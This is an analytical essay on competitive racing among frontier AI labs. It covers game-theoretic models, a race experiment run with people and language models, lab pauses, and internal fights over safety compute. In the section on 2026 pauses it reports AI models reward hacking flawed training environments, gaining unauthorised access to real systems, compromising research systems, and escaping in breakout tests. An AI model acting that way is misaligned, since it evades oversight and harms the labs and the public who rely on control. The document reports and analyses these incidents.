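Unlike these models, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives a timeline, for a scenario with three competing labs. The scenario covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. This period lasts 18 months if the labs race and 69 months if they follow a common rule on the share of compute that goes to capability research.

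These are conditional calculations, not forecasts. The 18 months, the 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed and the number of companies come from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which calls its proposals tentative. Most of the other inputs are Gan's assumptions.

As in Gan's companion paper on allocation, a lab divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed, the shares are 45, 50 and 5 percent. Total compute doubles every six months. Quadrupling the compute for capability research only doubles its pace, but the research also speeds up as the models doing it improve. A lab at full speed needs about 15 months to get halfway up the capability scale and only 3 more to reach the top.

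The danger at any moment is the hazard, the rate per month at which a catastrophe occurs if none has happened yet:

*hazard = [h(F) + k(F) · F′] · e^(−S)*

*F* is capability, which runs from 0 to 1, and *F′* is how fast it is rising. The term *h(F)* is the danger of using a system of that capability for a month. The term *k(F)* is the danger of training a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet, so it matters only while capability is rising. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers at every later stage. A year of safety research at the 5 percent share adds about 1.03 to *S*, which cuts all later hazard to 36 percent of what it would have been.

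The total hazard over the whole period is *H*, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − *e^(−H)*. A 75 percent chance corresponds to an *H* of about 1.39. Gan assumes that three quarters of *H* falls in the second half of the capability scale, which at full speed means the last three months.

Slowing down gives safety researchers time to learn more before each level of capability arrives, but it also means the world spends longer at each level with a dangerous system in use. Which effect is larger depends on how fast safety knowledge grows. If it did not grow at all, delay would only prolong the exposure, and in Gan's calibration the racing labs would not slow down, nor would a common rule require them to. The 69-month figure therefore depends on safety research making steady progress.

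Gan's model fixes the safety share at 5 percent of compute and lets each lab divide the rest between capability research and customers. A racing lab therefore takes compute from customers rather than from safety work, and safety suffers because there is less time to learn. In the terms used here, the labs are refusing to accept delay, and delay counts as safety spending only in the wide sense.

Each lab compares the benefit of one more month's delay, measured as the reduction in *H*, with what the month costs it. Under the common rule the only cost is impatience, which Gan sets at 0.25 percent a month. The prize goes to one of the labs whatever the common speed, so it drops out of the calculation. A racing lab will accept another month only if the month lowers *H* by at least

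*Nr + κ(N − 1)π*

Here *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* is how strongly a head start improves the odds of winning, and *π* is the share of the industry's final value that goes to the winner as a prize. With three labs, *r* at 0.25 percent, *κ* at 0.075 and *π* at one half, the formula gives about 8.3 percent a month, 33 times the figure under the common rule. Of that, 0.25 percentage points come from impatience, 0.5 from each lab counting only a third of the danger its own speed adds, and 7.5 from the contest for the prize.

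| Case | Capability research (% of compute) | Takeoff period (months) | Chance of catastrophe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50 | 18 | 75 |
| Two labs racing | 11 | 27.7 | 53 |
| Four or five labs racing | 95 | 14.6 | 81 |
| Three labs, prize unaffected by speed | 0.33 | 55 | 12 |
| Common rule | 0.06 | 69 | 6 |
| Common rule, delay limited to 12 months | 7.7 | 30 | 47 |

A research share of 0.06 percent is close to a halt. Development still reaches the end of the scale only because compute keeps doubling, which multiplies it by nearly 2,900 over 69 months. Gan's model does not address whether the chip industry could sustain that growth for almost six years with so little capability research to fund it. The row with a 12-month limit is probably a better guide to what a government might attempt, and the risk falls by much less there.

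The common rule in the table would be best for the labs as a group. It doesn't account for the customers who would wait longer for better models or the people outside the industry who would die in a catastrophe, so it isn't necessarily the best rule for society.

### Contest or externality

Racing labs depart from the common rule because they compete for a prize and because each ignores the danger it poses to the other labs, which is an externality. Knowing which cause matters more would help in choosing a remedy, since sharing the prize weakens the competition, while liability for harm to others addresses the externality.

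Gan estimates how much the contest and the externality each contribute by removing them one at a time, in both orders. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which is 63 of the 69 points that a common rule would achieve, or 91 percent. Removing the externality first lowers it to 33 percent, so the contest accounts for only the remaining 27 points, from 33 to 6 percent, or 39 percent of the total reduction. The contest's average share over the two orders is 65 percent.

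The order matters so much because the two forces, the contest and the externality, multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger will accept three times as much of it for the same improvement in its odds of winning. The labs would put 0.33 percent of their compute into capability research without the contest and 3.1 percent without the externality, but they put in 50 percent when both are present. The 91 percent figure is therefore misleading if quoted alone.

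If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the contest's share falls to 69 percent when Gan removes the contest first and 20 percent when Gan removes it second. The average is 44 percent, so the externality's share becomes the larger one. The case for targeting the prize is therefore strongest for people who already think the danger is very high.

The calibration is also somewhat doubtful, because Gan assumes the 50 percent research share rather than deriving it from the market. He then sets the strength of the contest at whatever level would make racing labs choose that share. That level implies that a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5, which sounds reasonable but is not based on any measurement. If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, or the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, no strength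 of contest produces the assumed share. Gan reports that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent for the chance of catastrophe, but he argues that the chance during a full-speed takeoff should be higher than a general estimate.

The scenario assumes that 55 percent of compute spending goes to uses other than serving paying customers. In the companion paper, Gan cites a frontier lab's 2026 accounts, which put that share at 73 percent or more. The accounts do not show how much of this is capability research, but they give no reason to think that the assumed 50 percent is too high.

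The direction of the results is more robust than their size. When Gan varies the other inputs one at a time, removing the contest first always closes more than two thirds of the gap. Going from three labs to two lowers the risk, and adding a fourth raises it. This agrees with Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, although each lab Gan adds brings its own compute instead of taking a share of a fixed pool. If each additional lab also adds its own danger, individual labs may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases he calculates.

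In Gan's model, setting a minimum safety share without limiting speed leaves a high risk of catastrophe. Suppose a rule raised every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 percent of compute. Racing labs would put all their remaining compute into capability research, because better safety knowledge makes speed less dangerous. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 percent, compared with 4 percent if the labs also faced a common rule on speed. The labs in this calculation ignore revenue from customers, which surely exaggerates their response, since no real lab could stop serving customers and still pay for its chips.

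One lab's restraint also achieves less than a common rule. If a single lab cuts capability research to 0.06 percent, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. That reduction is about a quarter of what all three labs would achieve by making the same cut. In Gan's model, each lab chooses one research share and keeps it throughout, so it cannot later reward a rival for caution, as firms can in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing.

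Full openness, on the other hand, would end the race in this model. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and the labs would choose the same slow pace as under the common rule. Armstrong and colleagues find that information makes things worse, but they consider information about how close rivals are, which can give a lab a reason to hurry. Sharing the findings themselves removes the lead that labs would hurry to gain. In practice, labs publish late and selectively, and foreign competitors can read what they publish, so some of the race would remain.

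### When safety work pays for itself

All these models assume some version of what *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) states outright, that building advanced AI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely. *Information Hazards in AI Races* describes the trade-off between safety and performance as inherent. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) deny that making AI development safer has to slow it down, but they are writing about public policy. They mainly propose that governments build up the ability to regulate well before they need to. That could place little burden on developers, but it wouldn't show how much of a burden safety work is inside a company.

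*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) challenges this view more directly, by describing a market in which competition can make firms spend more on safety. One company supplies a language model to several others that compete for the same consumers, such as travel agencies that use the model as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The supplier and the agencies can both pay for extra safety training, which makes such accidents rarer.

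An agency's cost per unit sold is *a + b/M^β*, where *M* is the amount of safety training behind its chatbot, *b* is how much accidents cost it, and *β* is how quickly training reduces them. If each unit of training costs *λ*, and each unit of extra cost lowers the agency's profit by *A*, the agency wants

*M = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))*

Competition enters the formulas through *A*. An agency with lower costs makes more on each sale and takes sales from the others, so it gains more from safety than the agencies would as a group. With five agencies, products that are fairly close substitutes (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and *β* equal to 1, the formulas imply that each agency wants about one and a half times as much safety training as would maximise the industry's joint profit. But competition also reduces every agency's profits, which can bring safety spending back down.

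The supplier, by contrast, benefits from its safety work only through the fees it negotiates, and it has to leave part of the gain to its customers. It may therefore spend too little on safety even to maximise the industry's profits. The agencies would together be willing to pay for a safer model, but each bargains only over its own fee, so nobody pays for the improvement they all share. Frontier developers are in the supplier's position, so Tsoy's favourable result applies mainly to their customers.

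Tsoy also leaves out the two features that lead to racing in the other models. Safety training in his model never makes the product less useful, and he excludes catastrophic risks to concentrate on smaller errors such as toxic language or unqualified advice. His result and the racing results can both be true, since a firm has good reason to prevent harm that would drive away its customers and much less reason to prevent harm that would fall on everyone.

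Some safety work, such as fixing reward hacking or tightening security, also has commercial value. Other safety work does not help sell a model, because customers would not notice it. Examples are OpenAI's monitoring of models in training and Anthropic's 14-day wait for its own researchers. A powerful customer may even want less safety work, as the Pentagon did when it asked OpenAI for a model that rarely refuses.

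The first illustration can show how much a partial commercial return would matter. Suppose a dollar of safety helps a firm win the race by a fraction *a* of what a dollar of speed does, and set *D* to zero for simplicity. The same derivation then gives

*x = [(1 − a)(n − 1) − an] / [(1 − a)(2n − 1)]*

Safety can greatly change the outcome of the race even when it is less good for business than speed. If *a*, the business value of safety relative to speed, is one fifth, two competing firms each cut the share they put into speed from 1/3 to 1/6, and three firms each cut theirs from 2/5 to 1/4. Firms put nothing into speed once *a* reaches 1/3 with two firms, or 2/5 with three.

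Spending that pleases customers does not necessarily prevent disasters. If customers reward only politeness and reliability, firms will spend on those and the risk of catastrophe will stay the same. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes a similar distinction. It argues that much safety work is hard to separate from product quality, and that fierce competition should lead firms to fund a good deal of it. But it also argues that frontier companies neglect research into rare, catastrophic failures, citing a growing number of reports that leading firms have rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities.

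## Evidence that competition changes safety choices

The race models predict that a firm takes more risks when a rival is close. There are too few frontier companies to test this statistically, so two researchers ran an experiment in which paid participants played a small race game.

### A race for £2

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, matched online participants in pairs. Each played a company and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round, seeing the rival's choice only afterwards. Safe moved the company forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also paid more points in the round itself, whatever the rival did:

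| Player's choice | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. At the end, a winner or tied player who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. For example, a player in the 60 percent group who chose Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30 percent chance.

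The game strongly rewards being slightly less careful than the other player, even in the group where the maximum risk is 90 percent. Over nine rounds, the average length, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 points each. If both always choose Unsafe in the 90 percent group, each can expect about 7. But a player in that group who chooses Unsafe once, against a rival who always chooses Safe, takes only a 10 percent risk and otherwise wins outright, so the expected payoff is about 99 points.

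Of 471 people recruited, 340 finished. From the second round on, people chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time in the 10 percent group and 56 percent in both the 60 and 90 percent groups. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered a prediction that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60, but the data did not support it. People's willingness to gamble, measured before the race, did not predict how they played either.

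The 10 percent group took more risks, but the researchers added it after seeing the first results. South Africans made up more than two thirds of that group and less than a quarter of the 60 percent group, so differences between the participants may partly explain the gap. The gap is no longer statistically clear once the analysis controls for nationality and other personal traits.

The rival's last move was a better predictor. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high after the rival had chosen Unsafe as after the rival had chosen Safe. A player who chose Unsafe half the time after a Safe move by the rival would choose it about 70 percent of the time after an Unsafe one. This estimate comes from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 choices. In the kind of regression the researchers had preregistered, the effect is smaller and narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance.

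The paper's title refers to another exploratory result, that players who were behind chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead. In the fullest regression, after a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. That estimate is barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out the player's first-round choice (*p* = 0.113). After a round in which the player had chosen Unsafe, the estimates point slightly the other way, with leaders taking more risk. This may be partly because players get ahead by choosing Unsafe and then keep choosing it.

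Fernández Domingos and Han attribute the pattern to fear of falling behind, but the rules also give laggards a more mundane reason to choose Unsafe. Only a winner or tied player can suffer a setback, so a player who cannot catch up runs no risk and earns 1.4 points more in every round by choosing Unsafe. In reality, a company that trails its rivals can still cause an accident and suffer the consequences.

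The experiment also gave everyone a rival and the same prize to win, so the results show how people behave within a race but not how much of their risk-taking the race caused. Measuring that would require another group to play for the same £2 without an opponent, perhaps by trying to reach a fixed number of steps.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the game, each against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The models' averages ranged from 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Anthropic's two models were relatively cautious, averaging 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 33 percent for Claude Opus 5.

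Each model's play also varied much less than people's. Pham and colleagues grouped similar sequences of play and found eleven common patterns. People used all eleven, while every game by Claude Opus 5 fell into one of two. Opus 5 also responded far more sharply to risk than people did. It almost always chose Unsafe when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never did when it was 90 percent.

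GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe 54 percent of the time, very close to the human average, but for quite different reasons. In a statistical model that predicted each player's next choice, the rival's last move carried 48 percent of the predictive weight for people and only 7 percent for GPT-5.4-nano.

Some models took more risks when they were behind. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33 percent when it was last. GPT-5.4-nano's rate rose only from 84 to 87 percent. Adding players did not steadily increase risk-taking. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16 percent of the time with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. This comparison is a weak test of the theories about how many firms should race, because the payoffs in each round also changed with the number of players.

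The wording of the instructions mattered more than any of this. Describing the company's executive as a risk-taker instead of risk-averse raised the Unsafe rate by 50 to 98 percentage points across models. It is also unclear how well the models followed the game. When Pham and colleagues checked a smaller model outside the seven, it recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time. These results are a reason for caution about letting AI agents make competitive decisions, but they are weak evidence of how executives would behave.

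### From players to companies

The human experiment is more relevant to companies, since people run them. It suggests that players tend to match a rival's risks even when they have no investors to satisfy and no views about AI to defend, so this behaviour is less likely to depend on the personalities of a few chief executives.

We cannot tell from the game how large the effect would be in a company. A chief executive answers to a board and depends on staff who may resign. Companies can also talk to each other, which the players could not do. A setback in the game hurt only the player who had taken the risk, while an accident at an AI company may harm people who had no part in the decision. Raising the stakes from £2 to billions might make people more careful, or more tempted to take risks to win.

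If companies behave like the players, they are likely to take fewer precautions after a rival visibly speeds up, with the largest cuts at companies that are behind.

### Shorter testing in 2025

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, down from months. Its sources linked the change to pressure to release quickly and stay ahead of competitors. OpenAI said that more efficient testing, including automated tests, had shortened the process.

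The usual point of comparison is GPT-4, which OpenAI tested for six months after training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says it’s charting a "path to AGI"*. GPT-4 was a bigger step than most later releases, so a shorter test of a later model is not necessarily a worse one. The length of testing is also a poor measure of what it finds. In its assessment of the security incidents of summer 2026, Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits had not indicated misalignment that severe. It has since added tests that target the behaviour involved, which may help more than running the old tests for extra weeks.

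OpenAI does not always hurry when a rival launches. In July 2025 it indefinitely postponed a model that the public could download and run, saying it needed more safety tests. According to Liberal.gr, a Greek news site drawing on a TechCrunch report, the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released a strong model of the same kind earlier that day. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, explained that nobody can recall such a model once it is out. That is a good reason for extra care, and it applies much less to a model that stays on the company's own servers. But a company can also have a commercial reason to wait if it fears that its model will look weak beside a strong rival's.

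Comparing a company's testing times across many releases with the dates of rivals' launches would help show whether competition shortens testing. If tests became shorter mainly when a rival had just launched, competition would be the likely cause. A steady decline in testing times as automated tests improved would support OpenAI's explanation.

### Pauses and reassignments in 2026

The changes companies announced in 2026 went in the other direction. The table uses the companies' own dates and descriptions, mainly from Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), OpenAI's August post on pacing and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The last row is based on an October statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Reinforcement learning is the trial-and-error stage of training, and a training environment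 is a set of tasks the model practises on.

| Company and period | What it stopped or moved | How long | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from early April | About 150 product engineers, moved to security, reliability and privacy | Most teams finished by early summer | A model worth stealing and heavy internal use of AI agents |
| Anthropic, April | Changes to its training environments | About a month | Flawed environments arriving faster than staff could fix them |
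| Anthropic, summer | Outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks for the training environments | Models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests |
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's growing hacking ability |
| OpenAI, until 28 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Longer than two weeks | The same |
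| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, to 1 October | A model had gained limited internet access |

As with Anthropic's November decision, the pauses are safety spending in the wide sense and the staff moves are closer to the narrow sense, although Anthropic does not say how many of the 150 staff worked on security and how many on reliability. The 150 outnumber the 119 full-time safety staff that Glass.ai found at Anthropic in March, but their move was temporary.

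### Anthropic's spring changes

Anthropic began moving the engineers in early April, more than three months before it started the review that uncovered the summer's incidents, so the incidents cannot have caused the move. News reports nevertheless presented the two together. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), for example, describes the move as part of a shift of resources towards model security.

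Concern about theft is a better explanation, and that concern is partly competitive because a stolen model could end up with a rival. The effort still diverted substantial resources from other work. Product teams paused most new features, and some researchers temporarily left model training to work on safeguards and security. A company might do this to protect its most valuable asset, but it would not if its only aim were to ship as much as possible that quarter.

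The freeze on training environments had a different cause. By spring, Anthropic was creating environments faster than it could check them, and some rewarded models for cheating. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use and reinstated them only after repairs. It also found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed warnings from its automated monitors as false alarms. Competition may well have affected safety here by pushing production beyond what Anthropic could check, without anyone deciding to lower a standard. Anthropic does not say why it was producing environments so quickly, so this is a guess.

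Public pressure probably does not explain either change, since both came before the summer's incidents became public. The same is true of a smaller step in February, when Anthropic discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after noticing signs of reward hacking. All three suggest that a company will sometimes accept delay because of a problem it found itself, though Anthropic chose which examples to publish.

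### The summer and autumn pauses

A security incident best explains why OpenAI stopped. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI shut down a service used for training on 20 July, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research systems. OpenAI disclosed the problem a day later, according to a letter to Anthropic from the office of U.S. Rep. Casar. Because the first shutdown came before the disclosure, public anger at OpenAI cannot have prompted it, though OpenAI may have expected some.

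A second trigger came in August, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the highest level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules. This helps explain why the largest run stayed on hold after other training had resumed.

Competition could have affected how much OpenAI paused and for how long. Fortune reported that OpenAI's work on products for customers continued, and OpenAI later said that the pause did not halt all research. The company restarted the large run on 28 August, and Axios' *Welcome to the AGI era* (2026) dates the release of Astra to 3 September. The timing suggests that OpenAI was in a hurry, but the restarted run was for future versions of Astra, and the dates also fit OpenAI's statement that it resumed only once new security requirements were in place.

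If OpenAI had published its conditions for restarting before the pause, and outsiders had checked whether it met them, we could tell whether the pause's length reflected the work required or competition. If OpenAI had met those conditions on 28 August, the length would reflect the work it had to do. If it had relaxed them, competition would be a more likely explanation. Outside checks are still limited. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in 2026. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

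The September pause also began with an incident. This time, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems before it resumed training. The agents found several ways out, which suggests that the earlier repairs had been incomplete and that the second pause was useful.

Anthropic's summer pauses followed its own incidents, which it found by reviewing its test records. It began the review on 23 July and says that OpenAI's disclosure prompted it. The letter from Casar's office points out that the earliest incident had gone unnoticed for about three months and that nothing suggests Anthropic's own systems would have caught it. In this case, a competitor's accident made Anthropic more careful. The players in the £2 race also tended to choose Safe after a rival did, but Anthropic was responding to news of a danger rather than returning a favour.

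The influence of regulation is the hardest to see. Neither company mentions a legal duty to stop in its account of its pauses, though both may have hoped that acting first would lead to lighter rules later. The letter from Casar's office shows that Congress was pressing Anthropic for answers, but the letter cites Anthropic's post of 31 August, so it came after the pauses it discusses.

### Comparisons that could separate the causes

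Companies that had no incident would be a useful comparison. If Google and xAI tightened their training rules in August without finding any break-ins, then public pressure, fear of regulation or news from their rivals would explain the change better than an incident of their own would. To isolate the effect of regulation, researchers could compare companies covered by a new law with those outside it, before and after the law takes effect.

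The best evidence of competition's effect would be a comparison of how long similar pauses last at companies with different leads over their rivals. Public announcements are a biased sample, because a company has reason to publicise a pause but little reason to mention a test it cut short. Internal records of every proposed delay, including those managers refused, would be much more informative.

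In November, Anthropic decided to postpone early training of its next model until January. Because the company named the month in advance, the decision offers a small test of whether competition changes safety choices. If a rival launches a better model in the meantime and Anthropic starts early without finishing its safety work, competition will be the most likely explanation. If Anthropic waits despite falling behind, that will be evidence against the laggard effect in at least one real company.

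## How factions inside AI companies contest compute, staff and release dates

Whether Anthropic keeps to its January date depends partly on its own staff. At large AI companies, some staff want more time for safety work and others want to ship sooner, and a few managers rank their requests. That ranking determines what share of a company's compute goes to safety, even if the company has publicly promised a different share.

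### Who decides

The fullest public description of the process covers OpenAI in 2023 and 2024. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the company gave each team a compute budget and reassessed it every quarter. Between reviews, researchers with a new project could request "flex" compute beyond that budget. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the long-term safety team when its flex requests were rejected. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, also took part in those decisions. Both executives were responsible for models that needed the same chips.

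Different people control release dates. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for models that might cause catastrophic harm, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and makes a recommendation, which the company's leaders may reject. Since September 2024, a board committee has also had the power to delay a launch. Anthropic's rules of the same period left the final decision to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer. At both companies, a safety researcher who wanted to stop a launch had to persuade someone more senior.

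A rival's launch can reduce a safety team's compute even when the team's budget stays the same. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute, allocates 80 in the quarterly budget and keeps 20 in reserve. The safety team has 4 units in the budget and usually gets 2 more from the reserve. If a competitor releases a better model and the company gives its whole reserve to product teams, the safety team drops from 6 units to 4, losing a third of its compute.

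OpenAI declared a "code red" in December 2025, after Google had released Gemini 3, and concentrated staff on improving ChatGPT. The projects it is publicly known to have postponed were other commercial ones, such as advertising. Built In, a technology site, notes that OpenAI soon released GPT-5.2, but goes too far in concluding that the company was no longer considering user safety. Rumours about a competitor can also redirect work. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* reports that OpenAI set a model to work on a famous mathematical problem in 2026 after seeing online rumours that Anthropic had already solved it.

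### The company as a coalition

Richard Cyert and James March explained this kind of bargaining in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). They treat a firm as a coalition of people who want different things and stay because each gets enough of what they want. Members can agree on a shared goal while it is vague, but they disagree once someone has to turn it into a budget.

An engineer can read OpenAI's mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, as a reason to release useful products quickly, while a safety researcher can read it as a reason to hold them back. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reports that the company dropped the word "safely" when it restructured as a for-profit business. The deletion is weak evidence about safety spending, because the earlier wording never specified how much safety work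 the company would do.

Cyert and March use the term "side payment" for anything that keeps a member in the coalition, such as money or a promise about policy. A pledge of compute to a safety team is a side payment because it gives researchers a reason to stay, and the company gives up little on the day it announces the pledge.

According to the book, a firm rarely settles a conflict between goals permanently. It attends to the goals one at a time, so a break-in may put security first in July and a rival's launch may put the product first in August. Firms also carry slack, resources beyond what they need to keep everyone on board, which lets managers satisfy several groups at once. When chips are scarce, there is little slack, and managers have to refuse someone.

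### What internal lobbying costs

The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied what employees do when a manager has discretion over something they want. In papers from 1988 and 1990, they argue that employees spend time trying to influence the decision instead of doing productive work. Employees may also slant the information they give the manager.

An invented example gives an idea of the cost. A safety team and a product team compete for reserve compute worth *V* hours of staff time. Each team's share depends on how many hours it lobbies, but an hour of lobbying by the safety team counts for only *w* times as much as an hour by the product team. If the safety team lobbies for *s* hours and the product team for *p*, the safety team receives

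*ws / (ws + p)*

of the reserve. Each team keeps lobbying until another hour would win it less than an hour's worth of compute. Both then spend the same time,

*Vw / (1 + w)²*

and the safety team ends up with *w/(1 + w)* of the reserve.

If *V* is 400 hours and the teams are equally persuasive, each lobbies for 100 hours and gets half the compute. Together they use up 200 hours, half the compute's value, to reach an even split they could have agreed on without lobbying. If the safety team loses a well-connected leader and *w* falls to one third, the team's share of the compute drops to a quarter, although its research is worth as much as before.

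Milgrom and Roberts suggest limiting managers' discretion, for example by fixing a rule in advance. Such a rule limits discretion only if everyone knows how to apply it. A fixed safety share of research compute would end the quarterly contest, but it would also stop managers from responding to good information, such as a test result showing that far more safety work is needed than the rule allows.

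### Where the factions come from

AI companies hire people who already know one another. In the open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026 describe their careers. Tomek Korbak had worked at Anthropic, Jasmine Wang had led a team at the British government's AI Security Institute, and Mikita Balesni had helped found Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Before joining OpenAI, the three had started a paper together with people from across the industry. Researchers with this background have colleagues outside the company whose opinions matter to them, and some idea of where they might work next.

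Differing beliefs about AI risk divide colleagues more deeply than most office disagreements. Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic scientist, publicly put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, Hindustan Times reports. Suppose a six-week delay would remove one hundredth of the risk. For someone who puts the risk at 10 percent, the delay saves about 8 million lives in expectation, while for a colleague who puts it at 0.01 percent, it saves about 8,000. The two could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the delay is worth the lost revenue.

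These beliefs don't divide neatly between safety staff and everyone else. Korbak and colleagues say that 394 OpenAI employees signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, about a third of all signatories and probably far more people than OpenAI employed on safety full time.

Factions make their requests through their reporting lines. A safety team whose leader is a senior manager can argue for compute directly, while a team inside the research division has to convince the head of research first. Being inside the division may help if the head of research is sympathetic, because a request from a powerful division carries more weight.

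Equity inclines most staff towards growth, since a delay can lower the value of their shares, but some resist this incentive. Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote that he would give up all his equity for a one-point improvement in humanity's odds. OpenAI also used equity to keep former staff quiet. Kahn reports that the company required departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it and threatened them with the loss of shares they had already earned. After the news site Vox exposed the terms in May 2024, Altman said he had not known of the clause, that OpenAI had never enforced it and that the company was changing its paperwork. But the threat could deter criticism without being enforced, and Kahn's sources gave fear of losing equity as one reason for staying anonymous.

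### The 20 percent pledge

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced a team to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Co-founder and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever would lead it with head of alignment Jan Leike. The company promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

Four months later, on 17 November 2023, Sutskever and three other directors of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. The directors had the legal authority to do this, but Altman's supporters had a strong outside option, because Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire him and anyone who followed. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them expected to sell shares soon in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion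 and might have collapsed without Altman. He returned within five days. Most of the old directors left, and Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes their replacements as more business-minded.

The evidence is mixed on why OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, an episode often described as a safety faction's defeat by a commercial one. According to OpenAI, a review by the law firm WilmerHale found that the board acted because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, later said he had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If so, safety was part of the reason for the mistrust.

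The effect on Sutskever is clearer. He gave up his board seat and, according to Kahn's sources, never returned to work or directed the team again. They say nobody else on the team had enough standing to win arguments about compute. This corresponds to a fall in *w* in the lobbying example.

Sutskever and Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled for compute and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team, which still had about 25 members. Goldman and Kahn (2024) cite a Bloomberg report that OpenAI would fold the team's work into broader research.

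Kahn then reported that the team had never received anything close to 20 percent, citing half a dozen people who knew its work. Managers had routinely refused its flex requests even though its total budget was far below the promised level. The team did publish research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage had blocked its more ambitious projects.

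The sources disagreed about when the trouble started. Five supported Leike's account and said access to compute worsened after the board crisis, while another said the problems existed from the beginning. The first version suggests that the safety faction lost compute because it lost a power struggle. If the second is right, the pledge was already in trouble while its most powerful supporter was still active at the company. Kahn does not say how often other teams' flex requests failed, which would help show whether compute was short across the company or safety was a low priority.

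OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions, but it did reply to five senators who asked about its safety practices that summer. In a letter described by BNN Bloomberg (2024), Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said that OpenAI was still keeping its promise of 20 percent. He added that the promise had always covered safety efforts across the company, not just one team's. Altman posted much the same on social media, according to NDTV.

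The original announcement partly supports this reply. In it, OpenAI dedicated the compute to aligning superintelligence, called the new team its main bet, and said many teams would contribute. But OpenAI also wrote that the team's work was in addition to existing efforts to make current models safe. Counting those efforts towards the 20 percent would therefore turn a promise of additional research into a description of work the company was already doing.

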